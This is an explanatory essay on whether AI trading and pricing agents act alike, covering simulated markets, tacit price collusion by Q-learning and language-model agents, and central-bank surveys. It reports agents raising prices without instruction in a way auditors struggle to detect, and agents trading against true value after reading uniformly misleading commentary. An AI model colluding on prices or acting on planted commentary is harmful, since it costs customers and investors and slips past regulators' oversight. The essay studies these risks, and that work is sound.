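One of the two flash crashes that Kyle and Obizhaeva studied took place on 22 October 1987, three days after Black Monday, when traders in Chicago still shouted their orders across a trading floor. A very large sell order arrived at the opening, and S&P 500 futures fell by about a fifth within minutes, then recovered much of the loss the same day. So a flash crash can happen without machines that react in milliseconds. A seller in a hurry and a shortage of buyers may be enough, though nobody has counted how often the two occurred together in floor trading.

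## Whether AI trading agents act alike

Most of the programs that traded in past flash crashes followed rules their owners had written. Newer agents, built on language models, read a description of the market, which may include news and analysts' opinions, and work out what to buy or sell. Two firms that use similar models might therefore make the same trades without sharing any rules. Researchers have tested this in simulated markets, but there is almost no evidence from real markets because few firms let AI agents trade on their own.

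### Seven models and 64 scenarios

Ross and colleagues described 64 market scenarios to seven language models and recorded how much each model chose to buy or sell. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

They then split each model's trading into two parts. The corrective part depends on the gap between a share's price and its value. If a share costs $100 and is worth $120, for example, a sensible trader buys, which pushes the price towards $120. The residual is everything else, such as buying a little less whenever analysts are gloomy.

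For each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, Ross and colleagues measured how closely the two models' residuals moved together across the scenarios. The correlation was higher when the models were more capable on average. The researchers measured general ability, not skill at trading, using either scores on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU-Pro or ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers. Average exam score and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation between pairs. With ratings instead of exam scores, the figure was 47%.

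A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 was the correlation floor, the part that averaging cannot remove. Dividing the floor by the variance gives a correlation ρ of about 0.48. The table applies the averaging formula to these figures.

| Number of models | Variance of their average residual | If the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
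| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

With ten models, the variance is about 0.011, already close to the floor. At this correlation, a hundred models reduce variance only about as much as two independent ones would. Averaging answers probably overstates ρ somewhat, since a real agent would act on a single answer, with all its random variation. That variation wouldn't lower the floor.

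The evidence for a link between capability and correlation is weaker. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one erratic model lowers six correlations. The statistical test treats the pairs as independent, which makes the result look more certain than seven models can justify. Ross and colleagues call these frontier models, but the eight in the paper's appendix include several small, cheap ones, such as GPT-5-nano and a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. GPT-5.4-nano also ranks very differently on the two measures of capability, coming second from bottom on the exam and third from top in the ratings.

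Better models might also have more correlated residuals simply because they are less erratic. Suppose two models react identically to gloomy analysts, which gives each a shared variance of 1, and each adds its own random noise with a variance of 1. Their correlation is 1/(1+1), or 0.5. If two better models have the same shared reaction but a noise variance of only 0.25, their correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The floor is the shared variance, which is 1 in both cases. A large crowd of the better models would therefore be no less steady than a large crowd of the worse ones, even though any two of the better models agree more.

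Ross and colleagues recognise that the floor rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs the fall in variance. But they give one floor for all the models together, so they haven't shown that it is higher for more capable models. Shared residuals also aren't always mistakes. If a share's price has been falling for a good reason, several models that all sell a little extra may all be right.

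The paper's most awkward claim for regulators is that buying models from different companies wouldn't make trading agents act much less alike, because sharing a provider made no significant difference to how correlated two models were. If the seven models came from the eight in the appendix, two from each of four companies, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. A test with so few of these pairs could easily miss a real effect.

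In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) recommend limiting how far the financial system depends on any single model, a policy that this claim would undermine. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They prove that when many agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases has a similar floor. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they call fitting the theory to real data the central open problem. Until someone does that, it's hard to say whether a market with five different models would be much safer than one with a single model.

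### When the shared information is wrong

Ross and colleagues also let language models trade a single stock over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. In each run, all the AI traders used the same model and traded alongside noise traders, which buy and sell at random. After every round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between what traders had bought and sold.

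The price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders made up more of the market. The table gives the results when there were no noise traders left.

| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Average distance from true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The model that responded most strongly to mispricing kept the price closest to its true value. These traders were as alike as traders can be, and their agreement helped keep the price accurate. But the agents received a noisy estimate of the true value in every round, so they mostly didn't have to do the hard part of investing, which is finding out what a share is worth.

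In the next experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary mixed good and bad news, prices still followed the true value better than with noise traders alone. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. The average error with only AI traders in the market was then five to seven times as large as with only noise traders.

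Suppose the true value has just jumped to $120 and the price is still $100. An agent that believes the commentary lowers its estimate of the value from $120 to between $92 and $96, concludes that the share is overpriced and sells. Every other agent has read the same commentary and sells too. All the orders had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was mixed, but only 68% of Gemini's and 54% of Haiku's did so when it was misleading. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worse than chance, at 42%.

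These results come from three runs per condition. The commentary was also closer to an instruction than to a rumour, and Ross and colleagues didn't give it to human traders or ordinary trading programs. Traders at a bank would probably sell a lot too if their managers sent each of them eight notes a day saying that the official valuation was too high.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of using the same model from the effect of reading the same news, because no run mixed different models. Ross and colleagues treat the commentary mathematically as a shock to every agent, whichever company made its model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of a shared news source than about that of a shared model.

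That danger is older than language models. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The Dow fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, and many traders blamed programs that scanned headlines. Language models can read much more than headlines, so a false story has more ways to reach them. They could also be better at noticing that a story is false, but in an experiment where every piece of commentary agreed, they had little to check it against.

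Other simulations have produced conflicting results on whether language models trade like people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested them in a standard laboratory market where people reliably produce bubbles, meaning prices far above what an asset is worth. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's value, whether all the traders used one model or different models competed. Their written strategies also varied less than people's. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that AI agents in a simulated auction showed classic patterns of human investor behaviour.

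Even in a market without bubbles, everybody could sell at the same time. Agents that agree on what an asset is worth will keep its price steady as long as they are right. Ross and colleagues saw this before they added the misleading commentary.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Agents can also act alike because each has learned that doing so is profitable. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders were Q-learning algorithms, not language models. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a score for each possible action, tries actions, and adjusts the scores according to the profit it makes.

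In these simulations, several algorithms have better information about an asset's value than the rest of the market. If they compete hard, they rush to buy an underpriced asset, and the price rises before any of them has made much money. If they all buy cautiously, the price stays low for longer and each makes more, at the expense of the investors who sell to them. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition.

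Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen. In the first, the algorithms in effect learn to punish one another. Each holds back as long as price movements are consistent with the others holding back too. If the price moves too far, which suggests that one of them has traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while and the extra profit disappears. This works only when others do little random trading, because otherwise the algorithms can't distinguish a rival's large order from noise.

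The second mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", needs no threat of punishment. Suppose a cautious order always earns $5, while an aggressive one either earns $30 or loses $10, with equal chances. The aggressive order is better, earning $10 on average. But if an algorithm tries it once and loses $10, its estimate of what aggressive orders earn drops below $5. It goes back to cautious orders and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. If it wins $30 on the first attempt instead, it keeps placing aggressive orders, and its estimate tends to come down towards the true average.

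At least half of the algorithms in this example would abandon the better strategy. The simulated traders experimented many times, though less and less often, so the bias built up more gradually. Because they all learned the same way, they all became too cautious, and this shared caution increased their profits.

A regulator would have trouble with either mechanism, but especially with artificial stupidity. There are no messages to find, and an auditor who tested one algorithm alone would see a program that trades poorly. The harm appears only in the market as a whole, where prices reflect new information more slowly and other investors pay more to trade.

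The same learning bias can make a market fragile. In research summarised by the European Central Bank (ECB), Q-learning algorithms invested in a fund that might default. Withdrawing their money gave them a small, certain return, while staying risked getting nothing. Every default lowered the score for staying, so the algorithms learned to withdraw too often. The ECB calls this intrinsically different from collusion because it doesn't produce extra profit. But the cause looks much like artificial stupidity, in which an algorithm avoids an action after bad results and then stops learning about it. When language models played the investors, their beliefs varied more and they coordinated less well, which counts against the idea that they will always move as a herd.

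It is unclear how much of this would happen outside a simulation. Q-learning traders need many rounds against the same rivals under stable conditions, which real markets rarely offer. A firm would also be unlikely to keep a program that had learned to trade too cautiously if a human trader could see the missed profits.

### How much trading firms give to AI agents

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank's fourth joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority on AI use. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked about AI agents. Firms could report more than one kind of use.

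| How firms used AI agents | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people make | 80% |
| To carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| To act alone, except where certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| To start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9% of respondents used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers.

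JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in thinking so, but the survey supports them for now.

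The fast trading programs of 2010 placed orders without a person approving each one, and their successors still do, so these figures don't mean that people make most trades. Firms have so far not allowed general-purpose AI agents to do the same. The survey also counts firms rather than money, so two large firms with autonomous agents could matter more than fifty small ones without them. It covers firms that chose to answer, and the regulators don't present it as a full picture of the industry.

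Firms may depend on the same technology well before their agents trade. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered highly important, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. An outage at one cloud company could therefore stop many firms at once, although firms that share a cloud company may still use models that produce different results. A faulty update to a shared risk system could also give them all the same wrong figure, as 凤凰网 points out, much as Equifax's coding error did for lenders. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth.

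### What central banks expect

The Bank of England's view has changed over about a year, although AI agents have done little trading in that time. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he mentioned herding as something to watch (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first was about existing risks and the second was about what agents could do if firms gave them more freedom.

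The committee expressed a similar view two weeks later in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The report concluded that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and warned that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considers the use of AI agents in the system's most important functions limited. It wants safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give to agents.

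Some of the committee's concerns involve bank customers' agents rather than trading firms. Many customers leave their savings in accounts with poor interest rates because moving them is a chore, and banks rely on this. If 200,000 customers of one bank had agents that each moved £10,000 to a better account on the same morning, the bank would lose £2 billion of deposits, even though every agent had done what its owner wanted. The committee makes the same general point, that agents could put pressure on the system even when each one works as intended.

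An earlier Bank policy paper, summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, suggested that AI might also reduce herding, since better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could make firms behave less alike. A model given an investor's age, debts and plans could advise her differently from her neighbour. Ross and colleagues' scenarios allowed little such personalisation because every model was given the same situations and task.

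Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. In April 2026, Breeden replied that the Bank disagreed and was already running simulations, focused on herding that could worsen selloffs (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The Bank is doing part of this work through *Project Logos*, a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project will simulate a financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers, dividing money between investments. It will compare them with managers that follow simple written rules under the same conditions. The researchers want to learn what makes the models' decisions more or less correlated, whether the models amplify losses under stress, and whether any intervention changes their behaviour.

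The comparison with rule-based managers fills a gap in Ross and colleagues' study, which compared language models only with traders that act at random. Almost any trader with a decent estimate of a share's value will beat random trading on a normal day. A regulator needs to know whether language models herd more than the programs that firms already use, some of which sold together in August 2007 and May 2010. The comparison would be even more useful if Project Logos gave misleading news to markets with one model and to markets with several, because that would show how much using different models improves safety. BIS plans to publish a working prototype and a report but has not yet published any results from the project.

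## What pricing algorithms show

Anyone watching prices can see a flash crash, but when software sets the price of petrol or apartments, the harm may be a price that hardly moves. If every petrol station in a town charges two cents a litre too much, drivers lose money every day and nothing looks wrong. Low variance helped the bank in the loan example, but in a market with few sellers it can be a sign that prices are too high.

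Competition can also produce steady prices, so they don't prove collusion. Many of the studies below use the same simulated market, in which a product costs $1 to make. Two competing sellers would each charge about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about $1.92. The variance is zero in both cases, so an investigator has to know the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices to tell them apart.

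### How rivals can keep prices high without an agreement

In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to punish a price cut. A standard calculation shows when this expectation is enough to stop anyone from cutting.

Suppose n firms sell identical products, and at the monopoly price they would earn $100 a day between them, or 100/n each. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost $100 that day. From the next day on, its rivals sell at cost and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of $1 of profit tomorrow. Keeping the price high is then worth:

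(100/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 100/[n(1−δ)]

Cutting the price is worth 100. So no firm gains by cutting if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 1/2, and four firms need 3/4.

Most firms meet this condition easily. If a firm values next year's profit at 95% of this year's and its rivals take a year to respond, the discount factor is 0.95, which is enough for 20 firms to collude. If the rivals respond the next day, the factor is about 0.99986, which is enough for about 7,000 firms. Nobody expects 7,000 firms to collude, so something other than impatience must usually prevent collusion.

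The condition shows that high prices could last, but competitive prices are stable too, and the firms first have to settle on a high price without discussing it. They also have to notice when one of them cuts its price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) work out how much harder collusion becomes when a cut can go unnoticed. In the example with two firms, if the rival notices a cut with probability d, the required discount factor is 1/(1+d). It rises from 1/2 when the rival always notices to 2/3 when the rival notices half the time.

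Researchers often measure collusion with a profit index:

Index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% when sellers earn what they would under competition and 100% when they earn as much as a monopolist who owned them all. The competitive price in these studies is usually above cost because the products differ slightly, so a seller doesn't lose every customer to a cheaper rival. The index can mislead when prices go above the monopoly level. Some customers then stop buying and profits fall, so the index may drop below zero even though the remaining customers pay more than a monopolist would charge.

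### Algorithms that learn to charge more

The current debate largely began with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. They had two Q-learning algorithms, which keep a score for each possible action, set prices in the simulated market. The algorithms were not told to cooperate and could respond only to the previous round's prices. Their profit index usually ended up between 70% and 90%. In the main set-up, the index was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

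Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both gradually returned to the old price over several more rounds. This response usually made the original cut unprofitable, as the theory of tacit collusion requires.

High prices alone would have been weaker evidence, because algorithms that haven't finished learning can produce them too. A few bad results can lead an algorithm to avoid low prices, much as early losses led the simulated traders to avoid aggressive orders. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews several papers that make this kind of criticism. Some find that prices can look collusive merely because the algorithms explored too little. Another finds that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices.

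The forced price cut helps to separate the two explanations, because there is no particular reason to expect an algorithm that had failed to learn to retaliate. But a real shop is unlikely to use Q-learning, because the algorithms often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take centuries at one price a day.

Many firms use a simpler method. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then choose the price that would earn the most on that curve. Suppose each of two sellers sells 250 − 100p + 40r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is $1.56 and the monopoly price is $2.08. If a seller raises its price by 10 cents and its rival doesn't, it loses 10 units of sales. But if the two prices have always risen together, it has lost only 6 units for each 10-cent increase. A seller that ignores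 its rival will therefore underestimate how many sales it would lose by raising its price alone, and the most profitable price on its fitted curve will be $2.08. Both sellers then charge the monopoly price without either threatening or punishing the other.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that prices can start moving together without any coordination. In its model, firms first try random prices, then set prices using their fitted curves. Prices end up above the competitive level if the firms' early prices were similar and all on the same side of that level. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible starting points meet this condition.

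Wu and Zeevi (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. If sellers keep trying random prices instead of stopping after an initial phase, prices converge on the competitive level. In their model, a seller also earns more if it includes its rivals' prices in its demand curve, so every seller has a reason to do so, and once all of them do, the market is competitive. Which result applies depends on how much firms experiment once their software seems to be working, and a manager may see little reason to keep experimenting when profits are good.

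### Language models and price wars

Language models can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last updated August 2026) tested whether these models would also keep prices high.

In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Before each decision, each copy received its costs, the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Neither copy was told how demand worked or that its rival was software, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

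Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions, both asking the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first also told the model not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second told it that it could try risky or aggressive options and that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. They ran each version 21 times and measured the last 50 rounds of each run.

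A shop owner could write either version without any thought of collusion, yet both produced prices above the competitive level. With the second version, the average price was $1.69, about 15% above that level, and the profit index was about 55%. With the first, prices were substantially higher and profits were close to the monopoly level. Missing information doesn't explain the difference, because models given the first version answered yes all 20 times when researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor would sell more.

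The models' notes suggest that prices were high partly because the models were avoiding price wars. Of 88,419 sentences about their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such sentences were more common with the first version of the instructions. To test whether they affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents, or 5% of the monopolist's markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

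In both tests, the researchers also erased the rest of the model's notes, which could have affected prices by itself. But prices moved in opposite directions in the two tests, so the sentences probably did have an effect. The effect was small, though, and fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars.

There is less evidence that the models punished price cuts. With the first version of the instructions, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other responded with a cut of about 1 cent. If the lower price continued, the response would grow to about 2 cents. A seller that cut its price by 10 cents from the monopoly level would still earn about 10% more than before, even after this response. So the models may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rivals wouldn't have started. But these figures are averages over ordinary price changes, and the models might react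 more strongly to a sudden large cut.

Newer models can still keep prices high, but results vary a lot. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, and found an average price of $1.79 and a profit index of 43%. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the first version, but an average price below the competitive level with the second.

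The agents' sensitivity to wording might also help regulators. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price charged by patient sellers fell from $2.31 to about $1.04, close to cost. In Garra's tests, a warning reduced prices but did not completely remove the excess. Firms have little reason to add such a warning, and outsiders would struggle to check whether they had.

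### Whether different sellers collude less

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same algorithm. Real competitors may buy different software, have different goals or see different data. Keppo and colleagues tested several such differences with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, running each combination ten times. A "patient" seller had a discount factor of 0.95, while a "short-sighted" one had a factor of 0, so only the current round counted. The profit index in the table is calculated from the average price.

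| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | $1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 49% |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 36% |
| Both patient, one using a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 87% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% | 0% |

The price rise fell from 22% to 10% when the models differed in patience, and to 7% when they had unequal data. Using models of different sizes hardly mattered. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning algorithm, prices never settled, and the price rise was 2% or 8% depending on whether the Q-learning algorithm had stopped learning.

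Lee's experiment seems to contradict the idea that diversity protects customers. Each market had four sellers, and the experiment used the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. All the sellers had the same instructions and could see one another's prices. When all four used the same model, the profit index was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level, not because competition lowered them. The next table compares mixed markets, in which two sellers used one model and two used another, with the average of the single-model markets.

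| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of single-model markets | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 2% | 40% | 5 of 20 |

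The index averaged 31% across the mixed markets and 40% across the single-model markets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The most collusive market was a mixed one, and it was also the steadiest, with prices settling in every run.

Lee attributes much of this to the models' opening prices. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Both lowered their prices in the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them, so a market with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. But the seller that kept the price up earned less than its rival. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged $1.85 and DeepSeek $1.79, and DeepSeek earned more because it attracted more customers. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave two copies of GPT-4 different instructions. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the lower price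 earned more.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, mainly because they use different baselines for mixed markets. Keppo and colleagues compare a patient and a short-sighted seller with two patient ones, the most collusive pair available. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the corresponding unmixed markets. By Lee's method, the baseline for Keppo and colleagues' mixed pair is about $1.64, halfway between the $1.80 charged by two patient sellers and the $1.47 charged by two short-sighted ones. The mixed pair charged $1.62. So replacing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered prices, but the difference between the sellers had almost no effect of its own.

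The data result has a similar problem, because Keppo and colleagues didn't test two sellers that were both unable to see each other's prices. In their theory, collusion gets harder when a rival can't notice price cuts, so it should be at least as hard for two sellers without this information as for one with it and one without. If that's right, the protection comes from hiding prices from competitors, not from giving sellers unequal data. Hiding prices would be difficult for petrol stations, which display them on large signs.

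The papers also vary different things. Keppo and colleagues changed the sellers' goals and information, which should matter according to the theory, while Lee changed only the model. The papers overlap most on the pair with different-sized models, where they agree that mixing models needn't reduce collusion.

The simulations also differ in how much the models reason and how many past rounds they see. Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model that could see up to 100 past rounds, while Lee set reasoning as low as possible and showed only 20. Such details can matter a lot. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents kept prices high when they chose a price every round and saw the full history, including their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents worked from summaries of their own profits and only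 occasionally updated the range their prices were drawn from.

One encouraging sign in Lee's results is that the market with all four models had a profit index of only 2%, and half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome. This could mean that enough diversity among models makes a market competitive. But every market with a GPT seller was unstable, and Lee didn't test Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek together without GPT. The pairs without GPT had an average index of 66%, slightly higher than the 58% average for those three models separately. The effect in the four-model market was also one of seven that Lee tested, and its statistical significance depends on the test used.

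The same caution applies to Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that more competitors break up collusion. They report price rises of 36%, 11% and 3% with three, four and five sellers, but measure all of them from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More competition should lower prices, and in this market the competitive price is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured from those prices, the rises are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three sellers charged $2.00, the price a monopolist would charge for three products, and four raised prices by about as much as two did.

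Differences between sellers can even raise their total profit. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price, and lost so many sales that their profit index was only about 14%. When one agent was short-sighted, customers paid less, at an average of $2.00, and the index rose to about 96%, much closer to what a successful cartel would earn.

### When rivals use the same model

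Sharing a model still carries risk. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse two sellers who take price recommendations from the same language model, which its developer periodically retrains. The model tends to favour high prices to some degree, and its recommendations follow that tendency more or less closely. If they follow it loosely, competition is the only lasting outcome. If they follow it more closely than a certain threshold, prices can settle at either a competitive or a collusive level, depending on how strong the tendency was initially.

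A made-up example shows how consistency could have this effect. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 if both charge a high price and $6 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $15 and the other earns $2. When the model always gives both sellers the same recommendation, a high price earns each seller $10 and a low price earns each $6, so retraining on the results would favour high prices. When the model chooses high or low at random for each seller separately, a high price earns $6 on average and a low price earns $10.50, so retraining would favour low prices.

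The correlation that caused whole batches of wrong decisions at the bank would make high prices profitable here. Cao and Hu point out that companies may have good reasons to set up their models to give reproducible answers, without intending to collude. Less frequent retraining can also make collusion more likely to last, because larger batches of data smooth out the random results that might otherwise return the market to competition. A hiring firm has good reason to want the same answer for the same file, but the case for consistency is weaker for competitors who set prices with the same software.

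This theoretical result covers two sellers and assumes that their outcomes feed back into the model. Lee's sellers shared a model that wasn't retrained during the experiment. Markets with DeepSeek sellers often became competitive, while those with Claude sellers mostly didn't, so sharing a model isn't enough to produce high prices.

### Petrol stations and apartments

Language models haven't been setting prices long enough to produce much public evidence. *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists only "a few real-world, empirical studies" of algorithmic pricing and says there is no overall consensus. The best-known evidence comes from older software.

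Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had detailed prices, because German stations have to report price changes to the authorities, but no list of which stations used the software. They treated a station as having adopted it if at least two of three measures changed abruptly at around the same time: how often the station adjusted prices, how large the adjustments were and how quickly it responded to rivals.

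A station might buy pricing software when its local market is already changing, so comparing its margins before and after adoption could be misleading. The researchers therefore used decisions made at the brand's headquarters. If a brand introduces software across its network, a station may adopt it for reasons unrelated to nearby competitors.

Fuel stations with no nearby competitor did not increase their margins after adopting pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the algorithms. An early version of the study, from 2020, put the rise at 28% when both stations in a two-station market adopted, and found no change when only one did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, 28% is a little over 2 cents, which few drivers would notice.

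Software that merely predicted customers' behavior better should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the rise seems to depend on how competing stations respond to one another. In the early version, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The delay could reflect algorithms slowly learning not to undercut, or managers slowly learning to trust the software's recommendations.

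Keppo and colleagues see support here for diverse algorithms, since a single station without the software was enough to keep margins down. But the study compares stations with and without software, so it can't show what would happen if two competitors bought from rival suppliers. Using headquarters' decisions also has a weakness, because a brand that introduces new software may change its pricing strategy at the same time.

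Competing American landlords often get their pricing software from the same supplier. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) identified which property managers had adopted such software and matched them with data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings that used the software rose more than in neighbouring buildings when the local market was strong and fell more when it was weak. This flexibility can help both landlords and tenants by filling apartments that would otherwise stay empty.

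To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily tenants switch between buildings. They then compared actual rents with what landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and with what they would charge if users of the same software also took one another's profits into account. The second fitted the actual rents better. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment, less than 2% of a $1,500 rent.

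This estimate depends on the model of demand, because nobody can observe what the same landlords would have charged without the software. If the model overstates how easily tenants can move, its predicted competitive rents will be too low, and the estimated effect of coordination will include markups that come from ordinary market power.

Even a correct estimate wouldn't show how the software raised rents. It might have used competitors' private data, which is a central allegation in the US government's case against the software company RealPage. Or landlords might have followed similar recommendations without any data passing between them. Baek and colleagues used Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates for Greater Boston to simulate landlords who each fitted a demand curve to only their own past rents. Rents still rose above the competitive level in many of the simulations. A rule against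 sharing data would stop software from using competitors' private data, but it wouldn't stop landlords from raising rents in the way Baek and colleagues simulated.

The German data similarly don't identify the cause of the higher margins, which could come from software that punishes price cuts, software that never learned that cuts would be profitable, or stations that use the same supplier and receive similar recommendations. Calvano and colleagues could force one algorithm to cut its price and watch how the other responded, but an economist studying petrol stations has to wait for a station to cut its price and then work out whether its neighbour was retaliating or responding to the same news about the cost of oil.

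## Whether failures spread among AI agents

An AI agent may pass an error to another agent, which builds on it. But two agents working in sequence can also fail because they read the same bad document or because the task was too hard for both. A failure is a cascade only if one agent's error caused another's. To establish this, an investigator has to ask whether the later agent would have failed without the earlier one's error.

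Suppose one agent reports that a contract ends in March when it ends in May, and a second agent then cancels a service two months early. The error cascaded if the second agent would have got the timing right with the correct date. If both agents instead misread the same smudged date on a scan, their errors were correlated, and cutting the link between them wouldn't have helped.

Researchers who study AI agents can often repeat a run with one thing changed, which an economist can't do with a petrol market. They can restart a run from a saved point with an error repaired, or put an error into a run that had succeeded.

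### A chain of ten steps

Many agent systems work as a chain, in which one agent plans, another searches and another writes. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chain succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Testing each agent alone would show a 2% error rate, but nearly one job in five would fail.

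If a checker after each step finds and repairs 90% of errors, only 0.2% of steps still go wrong, and the chain succeeds 98% of the time. But a checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same errors. The lower half of the table shows the results if half of all errors fall in a blind spot that agents and checkers share.

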